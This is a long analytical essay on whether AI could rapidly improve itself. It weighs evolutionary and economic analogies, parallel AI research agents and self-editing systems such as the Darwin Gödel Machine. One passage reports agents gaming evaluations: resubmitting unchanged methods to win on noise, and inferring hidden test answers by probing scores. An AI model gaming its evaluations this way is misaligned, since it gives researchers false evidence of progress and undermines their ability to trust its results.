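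Chess gives some idea of how much computing power human brains waste. The program Deep Rybka 3 played far better than Garry Kasparov while running on 2.8 billion operations a second. By a crude estimate, a human brain performs ten million billion, over three million times as many. Yudkowsky suspected that science wastes brainpower too, and that after subtracting all the losses, a moderately well-funded project might be able to buy as much effective thinking as humanity applies to the relevant problems. He didn't calculate this for science, and chess is a weak guide to it because a chess program doesn't have to discover the rules.

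An AI might also grasp ideas that no human can. Chimpanzees can't represent the number thirty-seven, and many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra. Yudkowsky sees no reason to think that the cleverest humans have reached the limit of what can be understood. He concedes that people seem able to grasp every future technology they can imagine, but this is weak evidence that they could grasp them all, since they could hardly imagine a technology they couldn't grasp.

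Other differences favour the human. She learns from little data, whereas a language model trains on trillions of words. Someone who took in 50,000 words a day would need more than 50,000 years to reach one trillion. She also learns on the job. After six months on a project, she knows which shortcuts failed and whose results to distrust. A model's weights stay the same until someone retrains it, so it has to rely on its notes. Ord lists both abilities, along with creativity, among those that METR's tasks don't test.

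Ord thinks a model's performance might level off, even with unlimited computing power, on tasks where there is no clean way to score its output. A researcher's judgement about which questions matter is hard to score, because the value of a chosen topic may take years to become clear.

Such abilities are easy to overlook because nobody has to mention them. Anyone who imagines a researcher also imagines her common sense, her memory of yesterday and her wish to finish the project. A program may lack any of them even if its test results match hers. Assuming that it has them is the usual danger of anthropomorphism, which means treating something as human when it isn't. Yudkowsky notes that chess programs surpassed people by methods quite unlike human ones, and that their skill didn't carry over to other human abilities.

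The same mistake can make people attribute human limits to AI. Yudkowsky describes a habit of Hanson's that guards against both errors. Hanson asks why humans lack each ability that people claim for AIs, and why AIs wouldn't face each obstacle that humans face. The claim that AIs could copy themselves holds up well, because humans can't do so only for lack of a way to read out and rebuild a brain. The claim that AIs are free from earning a living is weaker, because an AI company has to divide its chips between paying customers and research, much as a scientist has to divide her week.

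An AI can have both strengths and weaknesses relative to people, so "human-level" isn't a single level of ability. A system could be far better than people at arithmetic, equal to them at programming and much worse at choosing experiments. This unevenness might delay the self-improvement loop or start it early. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with roughly the general intelligence of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, might be able to improve itself if it ran fast and was unusually good at programming.

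Even for one skill, human level is a range, and people disagree about its width. Yudkowsky defends a picture in which the "village idiot" and Einstein are very close together on a scale that also includes much simpler minds. Some people infer that AI would pass from one to the other very quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* offers evidence that the human range is substantial compared with the space below it. Katja Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found that chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner's level to beating Kasparov. Go programs improved gradually for years, then went from never having beaten a professional to beating the champion Lee Sedol in six months, according to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017).

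People did the programming in both games, so neither case shows how fast an AI could improve itself. But they show that AI can stay within the human range for decades at one skill and surpass the best humans within months at another.

### Apes, geniuses and crowds

Some writers use real cases instead of an imagined one, and Yudkowsky's main example is the evolution of the human brain. By his rough dates, *Homo erectus* came 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative of ours, and *Homo sapiens* came 1.8 million years after that. If each gain in intelligence had needed ten times the effort of the one before, the second step should have taken much longer than the first.

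Natural selection is also a very inefficient way to improve a design. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of *N*, and if it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. Yudkowsky argues that if steady selection this inefficient kept producing gains, a mind that used each gain to look for the next should improve at an accelerating rate.

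He finds further support in the size of the human brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been of little use, better-designed brains would have shrunk and done the same work with less energy. But human brains grew much larger, so improvements in design must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

Yudkowsky considers the objection that early humans may have competed more and more with their brains. If so, selection for intelligence grew stronger over time, and steady progress depended on that increase. He replies that each mutation still had to bring an advantage to spread. But that advantage was measured in surviving children, which isn't the same as skill at research. He admits that a slight mental edge could lead to disproportionately more children if everybody wanted the cleverest mate.

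It is also unclear how much of the human achievement came from better brains. According to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, technical progress was extremely slow for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. Even if modern brains are only 40,000 years old, as some researchers believe, people had them for tens of thousands of years before farms, writing or cities. Perhaps the decisive change was the ability to build up knowledge through language. An AI trained on human writing already has that gain and can't make it again. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely begun to make this gain, since they still can't pass a complete skill from one mind to another.

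*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes a different objection, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Chimpanzee evolution wasn't mainly selecting for technology, science or culture, so simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at all three. Once selection began to favour those abilities, a leap was likely. AI developers have been looking for useful abilities all along, so they should have left fewer such easy gains.

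Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the parallel with evolution more broadly. Humans began to progress faster than evolution when culture let each generation keep what the previous one had learned. Under the heading *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argues that AI research has no comparable amount of lost learning to recover. Developers train each model from scratch, but each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all of a model's predecessors together used only a ninth of what it does, so saving everything they learned would help only a little. This is a strong argument against expecting a sudden jump like the one culture produced, but a weaker one against expecting a loop that compounds gradually through better research.

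Another common comparison is with individual geniuses, especially the mathematician John von Neumann. His brain was certainly not twice the normal size, yet he was far more than twice as productive in science as an average person. Yudkowsky takes this to mean that large gains in ability don't always require enormous increases in hardware. But he also uses von Neumann to describe the opposite outcome, in which companies can build AIs as clever as von Neumann, but millions of them achieve only a little more than one would because the easy discoveries are gone. Von Neumann's career shows that a mind can be much better at research than most people are, but not what such a mind could do to improve its own design, because he had no way to try.

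The best numbers concern crowds. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modelled a world in which each person has the same chance of inventing something. The cost of an invention doesn't depend on how many people use it, so a larger population produces faster progress for everyone. Better technology then feeds more people. If *p* is the population and *c* a constant, the two effects together give:

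d*p*/d*t* = *c* × *p*²

In Kremer's model, the percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to the population, so the population goes to infinity at a finite date. Kremer's figures begin in one million BC, with 125,000 people and growth of 0.0003 per cent a year. By 1960 there were three billion people and the growth rate was 2 per cent. The population had grown about 24,000-fold and the growth rate nearly 7,000-fold, a fairly close match for such a simple model over such a long time. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found faster technical change in those that started with more people.

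The long-run record of human population growth is good evidence that more minds produce more ideas, and that the feedback can keep speeding up for a very long time. It is much less informative about whether ideas get harder to find. Kremer also considers a model in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so percentage gains get harder to achieve. The population's growth rate still rises, roughly as *p*^(2/3), where *p* is population, because the number of inventors keeps growing. Both versions fit the record reasonably well, but the difference could be decisive for an AI loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

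The acceleration also ended, with population growth in Kremer's table peaking in the 1960s and then declining. His fuller model can explain the decline by richer people having fewer children, which is also Karnofsky's explanation. Copies of an AI have no such preference, but someone has to provide the chips they run on. In Kremer's simple model, the ability of each inventor hardly changes, so we can't tell from the record what would happen if the minds themselves got better.

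### How the choice of comparison fixes the answer

Each historical case lets some things grow while others stay nearly the same, and that goes a long way towards deciding which answer it suggests:

| Comparison | What grew | What stayed nearly the same | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution of the brain | The size and design of brains | The process that improved them | A self-improving mind would accelerate |
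| World population | The number of people | Each person's inventiveness | Growth accelerates until births fall |
| Chollet's civilisation | Researchers, money and tools | The human brain | Progress stays steady |

None of these cases involves a mind that became better at designing minds and then used that improvement in its next design. Both sides therefore have to extrapolate beyond the evidence from the cases they favour.

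Hanson defended his choice of comparison as an "outside view", a forecast based on how similar events turned out rather than on the details of this one. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year. In 2008, Hanson inferred from his list of earlier jumps in economic growth that the next one would make the economy double every week to month. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred to extend Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip. Yudkowsky mentions an online commenter who put the whole idea in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which have "a 0% success rate". Yudkowsky thinks the method works for shopping because one Christmas is much like another, and that such different choices of comparison are a sign that people are extrapolating too far.

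Yudkowsky preferred to reason from underlying causes, following the economist Robert Lucas, who had warned that a pattern which holds under one policy can break down when the policy changes. Moore's law held while human engineers designed the chips. Yudkowsky imagined engineers who thought a million times faster, and who in about 21 of our hours would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. He found it absurd to expect that they would still need eighteen months to develop the next generation of chips.

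He is surely right that the old curve would not hold after such a change. But the causes he prefers, such as the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the minds working on it, are very hard to observe, and he concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. A theory about causes can explain why an old trend should break without giving a reliable estimate of the new one.

### One program or many agents

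Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario centres on a single AI that rewrites its own software or acquires far more hardware, and gains a huge advantage without waiting for a new chip factory. He also discussed populations of AIs, but expected one to pull ahead of the others. Good's argument was closer to present practice in one respect, because his machine designed other machines.

So far, companies have automated AI research one part at a time. Ord's examples include a 2016 system that found better methods for training neural networks, a 2022 system that found a faster way to multiply matrices, and AI systems that in 2026 help write the code for new models and run experiments to improve them. According to Lambert, one researcher may now direct several agents at once. The agents are often copies of the same model working on different tasks, and their work goes mainly into building a successor. People still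 set the goals and control the budget.

An AI company that runs many copies of a model to do research looks more like a firm that has hired the same employee many times over than like a mind rewriting itself. Hanson expected a similar economy of copied workers, though his were to be simulations of human brains. Yudkowsky objected that copying human-level minds left out almost everything interesting, such as faster, larger and better-designed minds. Successive models have become more capable, so his objection still has force. But within one generation of models, companies can add research labour mainly by running more copies, and the comparison with a human researcher does not show how much the thousandth copy would contribute.

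## Whether many copies working in parallel add up

How much a thousand copies contribute depends on *λ*, the exponent on research labour in Jones's equation. If progress is proportional to labour^*λ*, a thousand copies make 1,000^*λ* times as much progress in a year as one researcher. That is about 126 times if *λ* is 0.7 and about 32 times if it is 0.5. The last column of the table uses 0.39, Erdil and colleagues' estimate for the chess engine Stockfish.

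| Copies | *λ* = 0.7 | *λ* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 25 | 10 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 32 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 15,849 | 1,000 | 219 |

Later copies add little. With *λ* at 0.7, the thousandth copy adds about 9 per cent as much as the first, and at 0.5 it adds less than 2 per cent. No university would pay a full salary for that, but a company might run the copy if it cost a few dollars an hour. Even with *λ* at 0.5, a thousand copies together make 32 years of one person's progress every year. Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that *λ* is constant, so an estimate based on ten researchers may not hold for ten thousand.

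The loss from duplicated work applies only to minds that work at the same time. A single researcher who thinks a thousand times faster doesn't duplicate anyone else's work, though she still has to wait for her experiments.

### What gets lost

Some of the loss is duplicated effort. Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas and 100 researchers each pick one at random. They will test about 63 of the ideas, because some ideas attract two or three people. If they all have the same ten favourites, they will test ten at most. People spread out partly because they trained in different places, and partly because scientists who want credit have a reason to avoid crowded topics. Copies of one model start with the same preferences, so they should duplicate more work unless somebody assigns them different ideas.

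Steps that must be done in order limit how much faster a group can work, whether it is made up of people or copies of an AI. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents rewrote part of an enormous proof in group theory so that a computer could check it. The result contains 30,298 linked definitions and theorems. According to a Chinese news report, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), the longest chain of dependencies among them is 458 levels deep. If every item took equally long and had to wait for the items it depended on, an unlimited number of agents could finish only about 66 times as fast as one. In tests on parts of the project, running independent tasks at the same time made the work 4.2 times as fast.

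Coordination gets harder as a team grows. Ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so nobody in a large team can keep up with everyone else. Copies of an AI should coordinate more easily, since they read quickly and can all consult one record, but current agents often fail to use this advantage. *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding* describes 20 coding agents whose combined output fell to that of two or three. Each agent had to lock shared work before changing it, and agents waited for locks or forgot to release them. The drop in output corresponds to a *λ* of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, although the account is second-hand and the numbers are rough.

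A looser system of locks caused a different problem: the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe edits. Sotala had expected that copies with a common goal would not leave the work to one another. These agents had no selfish reason to avoid the hard tasks, but the tasks still went undone. Separating the agents that plan from those that carry out the plans reportedly let hundreds of them work on one project for weeks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer, but struggle when they are long-lived equals with no clear hierarchy.

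Finally, identical copies can share the same blind spots. If *n* researchers each estimate something, and any two of their errors have correlation *ρ*, averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand researchers are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and adding more hardly helps. Human colleagues have correlated errors too, because they read the same papers and went to similar universities, but copies also have identical weights, so their errors are probably more alike. The correlation must vary from task to task, because copies can catch one another's random slips in a long calculation but not a false belief they all learned.

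### What human research shows

Good estimates of *λ* for human researchers are hard to get. Long-run American productivity data can't give a precise value, and the Stockfish figure of 0.39 measures the effect of trying more changes to a chess program, which isn't quite the same as adding people.

An example from mathematics has less precise numbers but shows more clearly how the losses arise. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts its proof at about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. They divided a job that nobody could have done alone, but the parts didn't fit together neatly. Nie and colleagues point out that authors sometimes defined the same object in different ways or used one name for different objects. Mathematicians announced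 that the classification was complete, but one large case remained open for more than two decades afterward, until two of them filled the gap with a two-volume work.

We don't know how much longer fifty mathematicians would have taken, because the work was done only once. Human evidence on *λ* generally has this problem. It is easier to solve with AI, because a company can give the same task to one copy, ten copies or a thousand.

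### Nine copies on a safety problem

So far the best-known experiments compare copies with people, not small teams of copies with large ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people trying to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Results were scored on a scale where 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

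Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The copies then reached 0.97 within five days. Each copy worked in an isolated workspace, proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared its findings and code with the others. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, including the experiments.

If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh as many as the copies. At $150 an hour, which Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study, their time would have cost about $17,000, close to what the copies cost. The results were very different, but the people were adjusting existing methods, while the copies could invent new ones and had the people's code to start from.

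Each copy also began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. When Wen and colleagues ran nine copies without these suggestions, the copies soon settled on a few similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this team scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score. There was only one team of each kind, so luck may explain some of the difference. Even so, the result suggests that duplication loss depends a good deal on how people organise the copies, and that they can remove some of it with very little effort. More detailed instructions, in the form of a fixed sequence of steps, made the copies do worse because they could no longer run quick, simple tests before more demanding ones.

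Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of copies could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Their experiment can't confirm this, since they didn't report results for one copy or for ninety on the same problem.

The methods the copies found also transferred only partly. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with the system Anthropic uses to train its products. The gain was half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect this was partly because they tested only one idea and used a simple way of scoring answers. They also think the copies tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with, so a method can raise the score there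 without working elsewhere.

In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to rid a small model of one known fault, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The copies converged strongly. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same basic approach, and for power seeking, 95 per cent did. In both cases the copies followed the dominant published work, as many human researchers might have done.

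This convergence did much less harm than in the first experiment. The teams still beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers, taking 6.4 hours on average. However, each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results. Starting five copies from five different human ideas didn't help. Perhaps variety matters less when the literature already contains a method that works, as it did for many of these faults, and more on a problem where the best known methods score 0.23.

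People can also push copies away from their shared preferences. Chen and colleagues required two further agents to discard any idea that an AI judge found too familiar, and the winning methods scored well above the human ideas for novelty. These methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the main tests but had mixed results in an open-ended audit. Sharing results also seems to help. When copies had no forum for reading one another's results, the score on sycophancy fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent of the possible improvement, though each condition was run only once.

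### Two enormous proofs

The largest collaborations between agents have been in mathematics. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, and the agents formalised it by rewriting it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, however obvious. Anthropic says people had expected the work to take years. The agents finished in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

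The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from the Columbia University group DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Any agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and the others could see which pieces still needed a proof. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

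The project also provides some evidence against the idea that copies share all their blind spots. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's argument, and the second agent checked and dropped its planned route. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a step another agent had expected to take days relied on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months. Agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. Copies that have been working on different things have different information in front of them, so they can make different mistakes even though their weights are identical.

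Anthropic later repeated the project with a thousand agents running an early version of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. One agent led and 999 helped (Martin 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). They claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database instead of Prove2Me, and no researcher directed them. They finished in 28.7 hours and produced a third as much text as the first team.

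These two runs are weak evidence of how much the extra agents contributed, because the second team also had a better model, a list of 59 intermediate milestones, and 47 results that the first team had already proved. Some of the speed-up must come from these advantages. If the first team had 50 agents, then twenty times as many agents worked about nine times as fast, which would make *λ* about 0.74 if the extra agents caused the whole speed-up. The second run does show that a thousand agents can work on one problem without bringing each other to a halt.

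Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups was a bigger job. Over 24 days, engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents started from a plan that divided the proof into 108 milestones. People did more here than in the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Axiom reports 34 noteworthy places where the agents' proof had to depart from the published one, the most serious in an important step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The project also produced a new result in group theory. So the agents did more than translate, but they still had thousands of pages of human argument to follow.

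### Why proofs divide up so well

In a formal proof, agents can divide the work at exact boundaries. Once an agent has stated a theorem in Lean, others can build on it while somebody else is still proving it, so a long chain of dependencies causes less waiting. If two agents define the same object in incompatible ways, the combined proof won't pass the check, whereas mathematicians working on the original classification could miss such a mismatch. But Lean doesn't check whether a statement means what the mathematicians intended. In a small trial by Nie and colleagues, agents translated only six of ten items correctly without review.

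The check also makes failed attempts much less harmful. If 999 agents fail to prove a theorem and one succeeds, the computer can identify the correct proof, and the failures have wasted only time and money. Good tests serve the same purpose for ordinary software, though they are less exact. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system, at a cost of $20,000.

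Most experiments give noisier answers than Lean, which rejects a false theorem however many times it is submitted. With a noisy score, more attempts can mean more false successes. Suppose none of the methods a team tries has any effect, but random variation moves each score up or down. The best of 150 will look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it is, and the best of 15,000 about 3.9. Chen and colleagues warn that their own best results are biased upwards for this reason. Some of their agents exploited the noise. In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that the researchers confirmed, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In the earlier experiment, copies worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

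Open-ended research often has no score. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the agents' achievement, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Everyone already knew that the theorem was true and roughly how the proof went, whereas a researcher choosing what to study next has no such guide. Anthropic says it chose the weak-to-strong problem because a single objective score made it unusually suitable for automation.

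Large numbers of copies should be very useful for AI research tasks that have a clear score, such as making a training program run faster. Other tasks have no clear score, such as deciding whether a new model reasons better or has merely learned to pass the tests. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in safety research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. Extra copies would help less with that, since they could all approve the same bad measure.

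## Whether a mind can understand and edit its own design

The researcher can become cleverer only by editing her own mind, however many copies of herself she makes. The human comparison rests on the assumption that she would know what to change.

### A map of the brain is not a list of improvements

A person with a complete map of their own brain, down to every cell and connection, probably still wouldn't know what to change. The map would show which cells connect, but not what each connection adds to a thought or which other abilities depend on it. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of a roundworm with 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain, and for decades afterwards they could not reliably predict the worm's behaviour from it.

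Evolution may also have made the easy improvements already. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned this worry into a test for any proposed enhancement, which they called the "evolutionary optimality challenge": if the change would make people better, why haven't they already evolved that way? A proposal can pass in any of three ways:

- Circumstances have changed. A brain that burned more energy was a danger when food was scarce, but it would matter much less to someone with a full fridge.
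- Evolution selects for something else. A talent for research may not lead to any extra descendants.
- Evolution couldn't get there. It works through small changes that mostly have to be useful at once, so it can't scrap a design and start again.

These answers allow for substantial enhancement, but existing drugs achieve little of it. Stimulants can keep a tired person alert, but their benefits are mostly modest and they often reduce sleep. A mind running as software would avoid some side effects, such as heart strain. It could also try changes that no drug can make, such as adjusting one type of cell in one brain region. But these changes would still only tune the existing design, and nobody knows how to redesign human memory.

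### What an AI can see of itself

An AI has an advantage over a human because engineers can give it an exact copy of its own weights. But the weights are hard to understand, since training doesn't explain what any of them do. They are more like a printout of a computer's memory than the commented source code a programmer would want when improving a program. If a model has a trillion weights and can take in a million numbers at a time, it needs a million separate readings to read them all once.

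Researchers have deciphered some parts of language models. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features that distinguish people and things a model knows about from those it doesn't. By altering these features, Ferrando's team changed how often the models made up answers. They were editing a known mechanism, but the edit was very narrow.

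It is also unclear whether models have special access to information about how they work. In one experiment that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did. Another team tested 21 models and concluded that their apparent self-knowledge came from similarity between models, not from special access to themselves. Even a model that predicts its own mistakes perfectly may be unable to identify which weights cause them.

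The evolutionary challenge also applies to AI: if changing a model's weights would improve it, why didn't training change them? Training has already adjusted every weight to reduce error, so most changes made by hand will make the model worse. But the three answers to the challenge also apply. Training adjusts the weights but not the architecture, it rewards correct predictions and test answers rather than good research, and engineers have been refining the procedure for years, not millions of years. The most promising places to look for improvements are therefore the scaffold and the training code. People wrote both in ordinary programming languages, so an AI can read them as well as an engineer can and, like an engineer, can learn what a change does by trying it.

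### Change only after proof

The most ambitious design for a self-editing machine avoids trial and error altogether. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with any program for its task, together with a proof searcher. The searcher has a formal description of the hardware, the machine's own code, whatever anyone knows about the environment, and the goal, which takes the form of a number to maximise.
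2. The searcher generates possible rewrites. For each, it looks for a proof that switching now will achieve more than leaving the program as it is.
3. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The second step compares a rewrite with leaving the program as it is, which includes continuing to search for something better. A rewrite therefore passes only if it is better than continuing the search. Schmidhuber proved that, as a result, the machine never takes a small gain that rules out a larger one it could have been expected to find, as far as can be determined from its starting assumptions.

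Jürgen Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to do arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine would miss some improvements even with unlimited computing power. In practice, many improvements are impractical to prove long before that limit matters. A tool for running tests might help one language model write better code and confuse another, and there is no theorem for predicting which. Schmidhuber's design remained theoretical, and according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable version wasn't possible until powerful language-model agents arrived. Those agents also rewrite themselves, but they use tests instead of proofs.

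### A fixed model that rewrites its own scaffold

In an early attempt of this kind, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code, scores them and returns the best. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. A new improver's score depended on how well it improved solutions to a set of test problems.

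With GPT-4, average performance rose over one to three rounds. The model reinvented or borrowed several well-known search methods, including one that imitates natural selection. An improver developed on one puzzle also did better on five others, but the gains were uneven. Success rose from 21 to 75 per cent on one kind of logic problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same procedure made performance worse. Zelikman and colleagues said this was not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed. The scoring rule also stayed fixed.

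The best-known successor is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It starts with one simple coding agent that has two tools and runs on a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring high scorers with few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the modified agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

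After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to view files a few lines at a time, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best attempt. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, which is why the archive matters. A version that always built on its latest agent did less well because one bad change made later improvements harder.

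As Liu and colleagues warn, better scores don't show that an agent has become better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that codes better will also improve agents better, because changing an agent's code is a coding task. They checked this with a version of the system in which the original agent made all the changes, however good the later agents became. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, so the better agents do seem to have been better at making improvements.

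People still set the model, the tests, and the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. Later systems relax some of these constraints. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how promising its whole line of descendants is, not only by its own score. It also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a system called Hyperagents also lets agents edit the procedure for making changes, with gains in several fields.

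### Why a scaffold runs out of improvements

A scaffold helps a model use abilities it already has. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem in one half of a test, and no chance of solving the rest. With one attempt per problem, it scores about 15 per cent. A scaffold that makes five attempts and always recognises a correct answer raises this to 42 per cent, and ten attempts raise it to 49 per cent, but no number of attempts can raise it above 50 per cent.

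A better scaffold can raise that ceiling by splitting hard problems into steps the model can manage, but eventually most of the remaining failures come from things the model doesn't know or can't reason through. Those gaps also make the failures harder to fix, because the same model has to think of the next change to the scaffold. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that when a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own work, improvement usually levels off within a few rounds, and that without outside feedback the revisions often make answers worse.

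This limit is practical. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent able to write any program could in principle write one that trains a new model, but they left this out because it takes so much computing power. Their scaffold also kept much of its value when the model changed. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. A better model can therefore start with the old scaffold's gains and find new ones. Whether the loop compounds then depends on how much the scaffold helps people, or the agents themselves, produce the better model.

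### Models that write their own lessons

Some systems change the weights instead. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes notes stating what follows from it. A standard training routine then adjusts the model's weights using those notes. Next, the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and it learns to write better notes by training on the ones that led to the best answers.

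Training on the bare passage raised accuracy only from 32.7 to 33.5 per cent. Training on notes the model wrote before it had practised raised accuracy to 39.7 per cent, and after two rounds of practice it reached 47.0 per cent, slightly above the 46.3 per cent from training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. In a second experiment, the model chose settings for its own training on visual puzzles, and its success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent. But settings chosen by people gave 100 per cent, and the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

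SEAL improves part of the improver, since the model gets better at teaching itself. But people still supplied the passages, questions, correct answers and training routine. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. If each edit spoiled 1 per cent of what the model had learned before, only 37 per cent would remain after a hundred edits. *STABLE* (2025) proposes a gate that tests each edit for forgetting and rejects it or scales it down if the loss is too great.

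Quality can also drift across generations of models if each one learns only from text that the previous one wrote, because rare things tend to disappear. Suppose a fact comes up in one of every thousand documents a model writes. A sample of 2,000 documents will miss it about one time in seven, and a successor trained only on that sample cannot recover it. Over many generations the text becomes more uniform, which researchers call "model collapse". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a very small share of machine-written data stopped larger training sets from helping.

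Model collapse is a serious objection to a model that learns from its own unchecked writing, but a much weaker one to a model that learns from answers a program has confirmed, or from experiments whose results it didn't know in advance, because both give the model new information. This is another reason self-training has worked best in mathematics and programming.

### Improving the code that trains the model

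In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions join a database from which the models draw their next ideas. The system does not work on its own scaffold or weights. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) lists several uses inside Google. One discovery recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent.

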